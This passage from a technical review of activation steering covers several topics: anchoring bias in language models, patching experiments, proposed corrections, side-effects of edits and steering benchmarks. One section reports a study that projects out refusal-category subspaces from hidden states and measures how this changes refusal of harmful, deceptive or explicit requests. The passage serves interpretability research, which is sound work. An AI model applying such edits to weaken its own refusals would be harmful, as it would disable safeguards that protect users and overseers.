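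Unrelated numbers avoid this problem, but the criterion for their effect has another. It requires a significant difference between answers with and without the number, and an average relative change of more than 20%, counting increases and decreases alike. The model samples its answers randomly, so even answers to the same prompt differ. If their standard deviation is 18% of the mean, pairs of answers will differ by 20% on average without any anchor. With 100 pairs, an average shift of about 5% would then be enough to meet the criterion, even if the shift were away from the anchor.

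### Where a stray number takes effect

To locate the effect, Huang, Bie and colleagues used activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with ten questions, six of the first form and four of the second. The procedure has three runs:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it again after adding noise to the representations of important words, including the anchor.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the stored activation for one token at one layer. The closer the answer probabilities come to those of the first run, the more that activation matters.

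For the first form, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and the subject of the question often mattered more. Unrelated numbers had a smaller effect, and it also rarely appeared in later layers. Huang, Bie and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The first run already contains the anchor, so the experiment shows which activations the model needs to reproduce its anchored answer, not which ones cause the shift. Restoring an anchor token in a late layer would have little effect because attention has already passed its information to later tokens. The same probably happens with late edits to a person's name. The estimate might still change much later, at the end of the question.

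*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) uses a better comparison. Its prompts begin with a slot machine that stops on a number, and the control replaces this number with a string of Xs of the same token length. The model then chooses among nine numerical answers. For one question, the correct answer is 27 days, the low anchor is 15 and the high anchor is 49.

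The next table shows the average change in the expected answer, as a fraction of the range of options, and how many of the 100 questions had an answer that moved in the expected direction.

| Model | Shift, low anchor | Shift, high anchor | Moved as expected, low | Moved as expected, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.112 | +0.134 | 98 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | −0.141 | +0.202 | 75 | 82 |
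| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.035 | +0.042 | 98 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −0.063 | +0.023 | 92 | 65 |

A shift of 0.134 on a scale from 15 to 49 days is about four and a half days. Llama's shifts are much smaller than Qwen's, and the instruction-tuned Llama's answers to 35 of the 100 questions did not move up after a high anchor.

Owusu and colleagues then looked for the connections between components that carry the effect. They defined m as the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the option that matches the anchor. To avoid a separate run for every connection, they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a swap by multiplying the difference in activation between the anchored and control prompts by the sensitivity of m to that activation. The most accurate version averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts.

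To check the ranking, they kept the highest-ranked connections at their control values and set everything else to its values in the anchored run. Keeping the top 5% recovered between 41% and 107% of the difference in m, depending on the model and anchor. Keeping randomly chosen connections recovered almost none of it. Ranking whole components, such as attention heads, worked less well than ranking the connections between them.

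Within each model, low and high anchors acted through nearly the same layers and shared about two thirds of the top 5% of connections. Instruction tuning changed the top connections more than switching between low and high anchors did. In Qwen2.5 7B with low anchors, the top 5% recovered 92% of the difference when ranked using the model itself, but only 29% when ranked using its instruction-tuned version. A correction fitted to one version of a model might therefore need refitting after further training.

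The metric is flawed because the anchor is one of the nine options, so the model might favour it because the same number has just appeared, without any change in its estimate. The change in m agrees only partly with the change in the expected answer, with rank correlations from 0.18 to 0.75. The correlation is lowest for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with high anchors, where the connections found may explain little of why the estimate moves.

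Both studies find the effect in fairly early layers of Llama. Owusu and colleagues find it in the middle to late layers of Qwen, so anchoring does not always occur early. Takagi and colleagues' probes on few-shot prompts suggest a similar difference between the two model families. All three kinds of evidence come from models released in 2024.

### Attempts to reduce the shift

The patching experiments show where a shift occurs but not how to reduce it in practice. Huang, Bie and colleagues separately tested several mitigations on two instruction-tuned models. The table gives the percentage of questions that still counted as anchored, first for "higher or lower" questions and then for questions with unrelated numbers.

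| Mitigation | Acts on | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.3 / 29.0 | 43.3 / 35.0 |
| Instruction to think carefully | Prompt | 38.3 / 34.3 | 46.7 / 37.5 |
| Background facts | Prompt | 43.3 / 62.2 | 38.3 / 42.5 |
| Request to reconsider the answer | Reasoning | 36.7 / 41.0 | 55.0 / 37.5 |
| Setting independent criteria, then answering | Reasoning | 19.0 / 33.3 | 34.5 / 50.0 |
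| Fine-tuning on unanchored answers | Weights | 38.3 / 25.0 | 43.3 / 27.5 |
| Contrast with a lower early layer | Output probabilities | 36.7 / 38.9 | 43.3 / 35.0 |
| Contrast with a higher early layer | Output probabilities | 38.3 / 38.9 | 40.0 / 35.0 |

The clearest improvement came from independent criteria in Llama, where anchored answers to the first kind of question fell from 23 in 60 to about 11 in 58. With unrelated numbers, however, the same method increased the number of anchored questions in both models. Only fine-tuning reduced that number in both, by two or three questions. Because of how the criterion treats random variation, some of the increases may mean only that the answers became more variable. The background facts can also contain numbers that should change the answer, such as the 27.8 million households in the United Kingdom.

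Evidence conflicts on whether longer reasoning reduces anchoring. Huang, Bie and colleagues found the lowest rates of anchoring in two reasoning models, but these were also much larger than most of the others. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly, using managerial decisions with a fixed scale of options. Anchoring was strong, and more reasoning did not reduce it. However, the study tested a limited range of reasoning lengths. GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens at every setting above zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620.

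An instruction to restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring on all five of Kraishan's anchoring items (p = 0.057). This is weak evidence because, with only five items, all the results would fall in the same direction by chance one time in 16. Although the instruction is a change to the prompt, it may work through the text the model then writes.

Only one of these studies, *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), changed hidden states to reduce a bias. It reports that activation steering lowered the share of biased responses by 26–32%, though one model lost some of its other abilities. Anchoring was one of four biases in the paper's "judgment" family, which also included the sunk-cost fallacy, so the effect on anchoring alone is unclear. The steering direction came from contrasting advice to trust a mental shortcut with advice to question it, not from contrasting prompts with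 and without a number. The edit is therefore closer to warning the model about shortcuts than to removing a number's influence.

### Subtracting the average difference

No one seems to have published a test of correcting a model's hidden states to remove the effect of an irrelevant number on a numerical estimate. Two possible corrections remain proposals.

The first uses the common steering method that *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes as "difference in means". For many questions, one would record the hidden state h at the last token with and without the extra number, average the differences to get a vector d, and then edit new prompts with

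h′ = h − d

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that this requires little computation at run time because it only adds one vector at the chosen layer.

A high number in the prompt raises the model's answer, and a low one lowers it. In a balanced set of prompts these changes cancel, so d retains only the effect that all extra numbers share. If the training prompts contained only high numbers, subtracting d after a low number would lower an answer that was already too low.

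The correction therefore has to depend on the number. Suppose the model's answer without the number is x, the number is a, and the shifted answer y is

y = (1 − w)x + wa

One can then recover the original answer as

x = (y − wa) / (1 − w)

With x = 1,000, a = 2,500 and w = 0.4, the shifted answer is 1,600 and the formula recovers 1,000. But w varies between questions. If the true weight is 0.3, the shifted answer is 1,450, and correcting it with w = 0.4 gives 750. If the number in the prompt had no effect, the same correction changes the answer from 1,000 to 0. An edit along a number direction would have the same problem, and would also need a reliable conversion from edit strength to the number in the answer.

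For some questions in the slot-machine experiment, the shift was away from the anchor, so a fixed correction would make it worse. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites similar evidence from other tasks that, on some inputs, a steering vector can fail or have a weaker or reversed effect.

### Restoring the state from a clean prompt

The second proposal measures the shift separately for each prompt. It would run the model on a version of the prompt without the irrelevant number and record the hidden state. During the run on the original prompt, this recorded state would replace the current one, either entirely or, as in distributed alignment search, only within the attribute's subspace.

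The experiment by Owusu and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Setting a small share of connections to their control values undid much of the change in m, which suggests that partial restoration can work. However, they did this to verify a circuit, and they measured the competition between two options, not the accuracy of the final answer.

At run time, this correction needs at least two runs and a decision about which numbers to remove. The tokens of the two prompts also have to correspond. Restoring the state once may not be enough, because later layers can attend to the irrelevant number again, and so can the answer tokens as the model writes them digit by digit. The experimenter would have to continue the clean run alongside the original and restore the state at each digit.

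Anyone who can write the clean prompt can simply use its answer and ignore the original, so restoring a subspace is worthwhile only if the rest of the context matters. In the Sapporo prompt, the examples supply the unit, and deleting them would lose it. One could instead average the hidden states from several prompts whose examples use the same unit but have very different areas. This would keep the format and cancel much of the shift towards any one value, but it would require an extra run for each prompt in the average.

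### When the number is evidence

Both corrections assume that the answer without the number is the right one. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) shows how hard this assumption can be to apply. Six models counted the errors in 123 passages. Some prompts stated the true number of errors, and others stated a number that was too high or too low by two.

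When the stated number rose by four, the counts from the four GPT and Claude models rose by 3.28 to 3.74. The counts were nearly perfect when the stated number was true, but a false number misled the models just as effectively. Yang notes that the experiment can't separate anchoring from following the instruction, which told the models that the text had exactly that many errors. Removing the number's influence would make the counts more accurate when the number is false but less accurate when it is true.

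The counts from the two Gemini models moved by only 0.14 and 0.21, but they were still two to three errors too low on average, even when the prompt gave the true number. A correction that only makes a model's answers stable could likewise leave them inaccurate.

A fair test would therefore present the same number in two ways. After asking a model for the area of Sapporo in square kilometres, the experimenter would ask again with one of two additions:

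- A slot machine stopped on 600.
- A recent survey measured Sapporo's area as 600.

For each addition, the weight on the number is

w = (answer with the number − answer without it) / (number − answer without it)

Suppose the model's answer is 1,121 on its own, 1,100 after the slot machine and 650 after the survey. The weights are 0.04 for the slot machine and 0.90 for the survey. A good correction would bring the slot machine's weight close to zero and leave the survey's unchanged. The test should use numbers above and below the model's own answer, and should include cases where the survey is right and that answer is wrong. The experimenter could then check whether the correction improves overall accuracy, not just stability.

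Solved examples would form a third condition, between the slot machine and the survey. The prompt could describe the example cities either as a random sample of the world's cities or as cities chosen for being about the same size as the target. Only the second description would justify moving the answer towards the examples' mean.

An edit that depends only on the number would fail this test because it would subtract the same amount after the slot machine as after the survey. Restoring the state from a clean prompt could pass, but only if someone had already decided to remove the shift caused by the slot machine's number and keep the one caused by the survey's.

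## Effects on abilities beyond the edited attribute

An edit to Karl Popper's birth year could leave his death year at 1994 but damage the model's other abilities. The model might get unrelated facts wrong, such as the population of Zittau, or reason poorly, for example by making mistakes in arithmetic. It might also ignore instructions, such as a request to answer in one word, or stop writing coherent sentences. A test for one of these failures can miss the others.

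The numerical editing studies tested few effects beyond the edited attribute. Heinzerling and Inui checked other numerical attributes, and RAVEL adds a few categorical facts about the same entity. The comparison questions of El-Shangiti and colleagues require simple reasoning, but only about the edited attribute. Wurgaft and colleagues came closest to measuring fluency. They found that straight edits sometimes made unrelated tokens more probable than any valid answer, but they looked only at the next token. None of these studies appears to have measured effects on facts about other entities, general reasoning, instruction following or the quality of longer text.

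Most of the evidence therefore comes from edits to behaviours and topics, and it may overstate how much editing numbers would harm other abilities. Behavioural steering typically changes every token the model writes. An edit confined to Popper's name can affect only what comes after his name, so it does nothing in a prompt that doesn't mention him.

### Asymmetric effects between behaviours

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested whether the overlap between two behaviours' subspaces predicts how much an edit to one changes the other. They used six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The main experiment covers five kinds of request that a model might refuse: harmful, copyright-infringing, sexually explicit, deceptive or malicious, and against policy. For each category, the procedure is:

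1. Give the model each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse, and subtract one hidden state at the last token from the other.
2. Use PCA to find the two directions along which these differences vary most. They span the category's subspace.
3. Remove this subspace from the hidden states while the model answers requests from each category, and record the change in log P(refuse) − log P(comply).

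Completely removing the two directions gives h′ = h − BBᵀh, where the directions are the orthonormal columns of B. The overlap between two subspaces is the average squared cosine of the angles between them, which is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Before measuring overlap, Sharma and colleagues removed the two directions that best tracked whether the model refused or complied, because these made all the categories look alike.

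The table gives averages over the last 12 layers of the three smaller models.

| Model | Overlap | Effect on own category | Effect on other categories | Effect of a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.667 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.266 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.332 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

Removing one category's subspace changed the other categories 91% to 96% as much as it changed that category. Gemma's subspaces overlap less than half as much as Llama's, yet the effects spread to other categories at least as completely in Gemma.

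The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected harmful and sexually explicit ones, while the reverse edits had little effect. Overlap can't explain this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. It also didn't reliably predict effect size. The correlation between the two was about 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B, which accounts for 12% of the variance, and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B. Mistral Small 24B showed a different pattern. Strong effects occurred mainly when overlap was high and the removed subspace was also close to the directions that track the decision to refuse.

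The design may have weakened the relationship, because Sharma and colleagues excluded the decision directions when they measured overlap but removed subspaces that still included them. An edit that removes part of a shared refusal signal will affect every category, regardless of how much the rest of the subspaces overlap.

The random baseline is also of limited use as a comparison. A random two-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space contains on average only 0.05% of a hidden state's squared length, so removing it hardly changes the state. The learned subspaces had effects 147 to 319 times as large, but some of that difference may be because removing them takes away more of the state.

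All five categories end in the same choice between two words, so they are more closely related than a birth year and a maths problem. They may be a better model for attributes that share a generic scale of magnitude, as Heinzerling and Inui suspect numerical attributes do in Llama 2 7B.

### Why a small cosine does not make an edit safe

If the direction for birth year has a cosine of only 0.05 with a direction that the model uses for something else, an edit of strength 40 still moves the hidden state by 2 along that second direction. This is a large disturbance if hidden states normally differ by about 1 along that direction. Edits that isolate one attribute from another are especially prone to this because they can be several times as long as plain edits.

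An edit can weaken everything else the hidden state encodes, even if the edit has a cosine of exactly zero with the directions that encode it. Llama models rescale each hidden state to a standard length before a layer processes it. If an edit is perpendicular to the hidden state and just as long, their sum is √2 times as long as the original. Rescaling then shrinks the state's position along every direction perpendicular to the edit to 71% of what it was. If the edit is three times as long, the positions shrink to 32%.

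A cosine also describes only the layer where it was measured. Later layers can combine directions that were perpendicular at the edited layer, for example if they compute a death year from a birth year. Cosines are also limited to directions that someone has thought to look for, and an ability such as reasoning probably has no single direction. They can help researchers choose which edits to try first, but finding out what an edit damages requires testing the model's outputs.

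### Searching for changes nobody predicted

Checking outputs usually means choosing the questions in advance. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automate the search for changes that nobody thought to ask about. Their method compares a model with an altered version of it:

1. Sort a large set of prompts into groups with similar content, and have both models write free-form answers to the same prompts.
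2. For each group, show another language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask it to describe how the two models differ. The description is the hypothesis.
3. Give the hypothesis to a further language model together with a new answer from the same group, without revealing which model wrote it. This judge scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model or the other.
4. Keep the hypothesis if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.
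5. Summarise the themes that recur among the surviving hypotheses.

To check that this works, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt each of 36 personas in turn. Every run recovered the persona from prompts about other traits. On average, 65% of the prompt groups led to a matching description.

They then examined three real interventions. The first was reasoning distillation, which trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The second used ROME, which rewrites facts in a model's weights, to make ten factual edits to Llama 3 8B. The third was an attempt to make Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses survived, averaged over three runs. The prompts came from Persona (statements about traits and values), BOLD (openings for the model to continue) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

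| Intervention | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten factual edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.67 |

The factual edits are the closest of the three to changing a birth year. The edited model was almost unchanged on the standard Persona test, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, but its longer answers drifted towards the politics of Belarus, Albania and the USSR, and described some entertainers as political figures. It also tended to turn conversation into assessments with rating scales, and more often endorsed dominance or justified harm. One of the ten edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so Pope and colleagues suspect that this content came from the edits.

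The unlearned model showed no detectable change on Persona, but on BOLD it more often left blanks, gave vague answers or assigned people the wrong roles. The effect was mild, with a random answer from one model outscoring a random answer from the other at most 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

A hypothesis can pass the test even if parts of it are false, because a description can help the judge even if only one of its details is right. The search can also miss rare failures and anything the prompts don't bring out. All three interventions changed weights, and ten permanent edits may do more damage than one temporary edit at a name. But the method needs only the text that two models write, so it could also compare a model with and without an activation edit. This would fill a gap in research on numerical edits, since the existing studies score a year, a digit or a yes-or-no answer and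 wouldn't detect other changes, such as a biography of Popper drifting into Albanian politics.

### Edit strength and the quality of the text

A stronger edit usually has more effect on its target, up to a point, and does more damage to other abilities. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both effects with DiffMean, the difference-in-means method. Their baselines include Pythia-2.8B-SFT, an older open model they had trained to follow instructions, and two newer models of similar size.

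Each model was steered towards 100 concepts, with ten instructions per concept and 12 edit strengths. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The table gives the concept score, then the harmonic mean of the other two, which is low if either score is low.

| Edit strength | Pythia-2.8B-SFT | Qwen2.5 3B | SmolLM3 3B |
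|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 / 1.44 | 0.29 / 1.77 | 0.29 / 1.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 / 1.01 | 0.31 / 1.78 | 0.32 / 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 1.77 | 0.34 / 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.96 / 0.09 | 0.61 / 1.47 | 0.80 / 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.04 / 0.05 | 0.97 / 0.47 | 0.89 / 0.19 |
| 6 | 1.11 / 0.03 | 0.83 / 0.06 | 0.27 / 0.01 |

In Pythia, raising the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 and cut the quality score from 1.01 to 0.25. The judge gave whole-number scores, so any answer without a zero for fluency or for following the instruction had a quality score of at least 1. An average of 0.25 therefore means that at least three quarters of the answers got a zero on one or both. The concept score kept rising at higher strengths because the judge could recognise the concept in text that no longer made sense. Similarly, an edit to a number could look successful if the scoring checked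 only the year in an answer that otherwise made no sense.

The judge's fluency scores matched human ratings exactly in only 42% of 150 samples. Most of the disagreement came from the judge giving middling scores to text that people found fully fluent. People gave an average of only 0.44 to the nine samples that the judge scored zero, so the collapse in fluency is probably real.

Equal steering strengths don't mean equal edits across models, because Castillo and colleagues multiply each strength by the largest position along the direction among the concept's training examples. So although DiffMean at a strength of 0.4 ruined Pythia's answers and barely affected Qwen's, this doesn't show that Qwen withstands steering much better. Comparing models at similar concept scores is fairer. SmolLM3 reached a concept score of 0.80 with a quality score of 0.69, while Qwen, at a strength of 1.5, reached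 0.94 with a quality score of 0.92. Both had lost about a point of quality at those concept scores. Asking Qwen to include the concept instead of steering it gave a concept score of 1.19 and a quality score of 1.70.

### Two benchmarks of control

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that covers personality, sentiment and language features, each at three levels of specificity. For enthusiasm, the target is enthusiasm in general at the first level, celebratory emphasis at the second and the word "hooray" at the third. Each combination of domain and level has eight concepts, with 70 training questions, 5 for choosing the edit strength and 30 for testing. GPT-4.1 mini scored three models' answers from 0 to 4 for the concept, instruction following and fluency.

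In Gemma 2 9B, DiffMean's combined score averaged 3.00 at the first level, 2.85 at the second and 0.09 at the third. Prompting without examples scored 2.96, 3.21 and 3.12. Setting a birth year to exactly 1929 is more like making the model produce a specific word, such as "hooray", than making it sound enthusiastic, so these results suggest that single-direction edits may work poorly for exact numbers.

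The separate scores for Gemma's personality concepts show what the edits cost.

| Target and method | Concept | Instruction following | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trait, no edit | 0.45 | 3.86 | 3.72 |
| General trait, DiffMean | 3.16 | 3.28 | 3.63 |
| Exact wording, no edit | 0.05 | 3.97 | 3.65 |
| Exact wording, DiffMean | 0.05 | 3.95 | 3.59 |
| Exact wording, trained direction | 2.34 | 3.50 | 3.13 |

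DiffMean seems almost harmless when the target is exact wording, but it also failed to produce that wording. For seven of these eight concepts, the search on the validation questions selected a strength of 1, the lowest value it selected anywhere. The trained direction, from a method called RePS, produced the wording much of the time but somewhat lowered the other two scores.

The other benchmark, *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a steered model can still finish a task. It compares prompting and several steering methods on Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in five domains: instruction following, tool use, mathematical reasoning, shorter reasoning, and recognising unsafe actions by an AI agent. The results for shorter reasoning on MATH500, a set of maths problems, are the most relevant here because they measure how much ability the model loses when the intended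 change is made. In this table, CAA is another version of the difference in means, and the linear probe supplies a direction that separates long from short reasoning.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, change in length | Accuracy | Qwen3 8B, change in length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 50.6% | 0% | 80.6% |
| Prompting | −29.6% | 47.2% | −41.5% | 77.0% |
| CAA | −19.3% | 30.6% | −3.2% | 81.8% |
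| Linear probe | −22.8% | 33.8% | −1.6% | 81.2% |

CAA made Llama's reasoning about a fifth shorter and lowered its accuracy by 20 percentage points. The prompt shortened the reasoning more and lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. In Qwen, CAA did no visible harm, but it hardly shortened the reasoning.

An edit can also do slightly better than prompting on the first step of a task but worse on a later one. Qwen had to decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or do neither. It decided correctly in 42.0% of cases with a PCA direction and 40.5% with prompting. But it went on to make the right tool call after a follow-up message in only 16.25% of cases with the PCA direction, compared with 24.5% with prompting.

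Some of the reasoning results are too noisy to use. On the AIME 2024 maths competition, one method raised Qwen's accuracy from 10% to 26.7%, and another lowered Llama's from 6.7% to 3.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so Qwen went from three correct answers to eight, and Llama from two to one. Showing that an edit leaves reasoning intact would require far more problems.

### Edit strengths that mean different things

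Adding a vector of a given length disturbs a model's hidden states less when those states are longer. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* how this can distort comparisons between models. They steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. When they fixed the layer and the coefficient on the raw direction, the effect grew steadily with model size, which made larger models seem easier to steer.

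But the same coefficient produced edits of very different relative sizes. The length of the raw direction varied between 12% and 27% of the length of the hidden state, without any consistent trend across model sizes. Wu and colleagues therefore used

h′ = h + c‖h‖v

where v has length one and ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state. They also chose the layer and c on some concepts and tested on others, and measured how much an edit favoured its own concept over a control, such as Paris over Tokyo.

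Steering then worked in every model, but the effect no longer rose significantly with size. The estimated slope was +0.31 per doubling of parameters (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73), so a moderate rise remains possible. With the stricter measure, even the raw coefficient at a fixed layer showed no significant trend, so raw units alone did not explain the earlier rise. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the combination of units, layer, strength and measure. They also found that the effect first rises with c and then falls as the edit degrades the output, so two models tested at the same strength may be on opposite sides of the peak.

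Heinzerling and Inui set their edit strengths by the range of positions that people in the sample occupied along the direction, rather than by the length of the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has length 100, and people's positions along the birth-year direction have a standard deviation of 2. An edit of strength 10 changes the state by 10% of its length but moves Popper five standard deviations, which is further than anyone in the sample is likely to be from the average. A study should report both figures, because the percentage indicates how much the edit disturbs the hidden state as a whole, and the number of standard deviations indicates how implausible the new position is.

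### Whether the model uses the edited value

If an edit makes the model say that Popper was born in 1929, the model may now represent him as born in that year, or the edit may only push the answer towards 1929 while everything else the model works out about him still follows from 1902. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) separate these cases with a task that has a known rule.

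The experimenters trained a version of Qwen2.5 7B to read a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They edited the hidden state at the token for this bit to encode the opposite value, but left the written token unchanged. If the model uses the edited bit, it should apply the next move to the new value rather than the written one.

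The edit did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits in a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Changing the next move while keeping the edit changed the answer to match, so the edit had not just inserted a fixed reply.

Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, a steering method that averages the outputs of selected attention heads over examples of a task. In the first version of the state-tracking task, a function vector produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples, fairly close to the direct edit's success rate. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace that held the bit, so it was not writing the same value in the same place as the direct edit.

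Shih and colleagues found a related mismatch in two tasks, converting verbs to the past tense in Qwen and translating English to Spanish in Llama. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical change in the hidden state when the model went from a misleading prompt to a correct one. Vectors scaled down to that typical length did almost nothing. Replacing the hidden state at one layer with the one from the correct prompt achieved less than 2% of the gain from replacing it in all the remaining layers. Later layers could still turn a steering vector into something more natural, and both settings were chosen because steering worked well there. Even so, the results show that a model can reach the right answer through an edit unlike anything it does by itself.

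For a birth year, the equivalent of the next move is a calculation that uses the year. After an edit changes Popper's birth year from 1902 to 1912, the model should say that he turned 30 in 1942 and 50 in 1962. If it gives 1912 as his birth year but still says he turned 30 in 1932, the edit has changed the birth year it states but not the one it uses to calculate his age.

### A proposed evaluation for a birth-year edit

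The following proposed experiment is based on these studies, and nobody seems to have run it. It would use 400 people who died after 1950 aged 60 or older, and whose birth and death years the model already gives correctly. Half would be used to fit the directions, 100 to choose the layer and strength, and the last 100 for testing. Each method would use the strength that shifts the model's answers for birth year by a median of 10 years in the second group.

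| Test | Example after moving Popper from 1902 to 1912 | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy | When was Popper born? | Share of answers within one year of 1912, median error, share with no usable year |
| Other attributes | When did he die? What was his profession? | Years moved in the death year per year moved in the birth year, share of other answers that change |
| Comparisons and calculations | Was he born before Hannah Arendt (1906)? In what year did he turn 30? | Accuracy, separately for answers that should change and answers that should not |
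| Unrelated facts | A sentence about Popper, then a question about the population of Zittau | Share of correct answers that become wrong |
| General benchmarks | A sentence about Popper, then a maths problem or an instruction with a checkable format | Change in accuracy, instruction following and fluency |

After the edit, the model should change its answer from yes to no when asked whether the person was born before Arendt. It should still answer yes for Martin Luther King, who was born in 1929. If the question is whether the person was born after them, the model should give the opposite answer in each case.

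In the last two tests, Popper's name has to come before the question, or an edit at the name could not affect the answer. The experimenter could also repeat both tests with the edit at every token. This is harsher than most uses of a birth-year edit would require, but the results could be compared with the steering benchmarks.

The benchmarks need enough problems to detect a modest loss of accuracy. Suppose an edit changes whether the model answers correctly on 10% of problems, counting both gains and losses. The 95% margin of error for the change in accuracy is then about ±2.8 percentage points with 500 problems and about ±11 with 30.

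To catch changes that no question covers, the experimenter could have the edited and unedited models write a few paragraphs about Popper's philosophy and run the search by Pope and colleagues on the results. The experimenter should mask the dates in the texts first, because otherwise the judge could tell the models apart by the birth year, the only intended difference.

Every test should also include at least 20 random directions with the same length as the edit, added at the same tokens and layers. If they lower maths accuracy as much as the birth-year direction does, the loss comes from the edit's size, and a shorter edit might avoid it. Random directions are a weak control, so the experimenter should also test the difference between the model's hidden states for two people born in the same year, rescaled to the same length.
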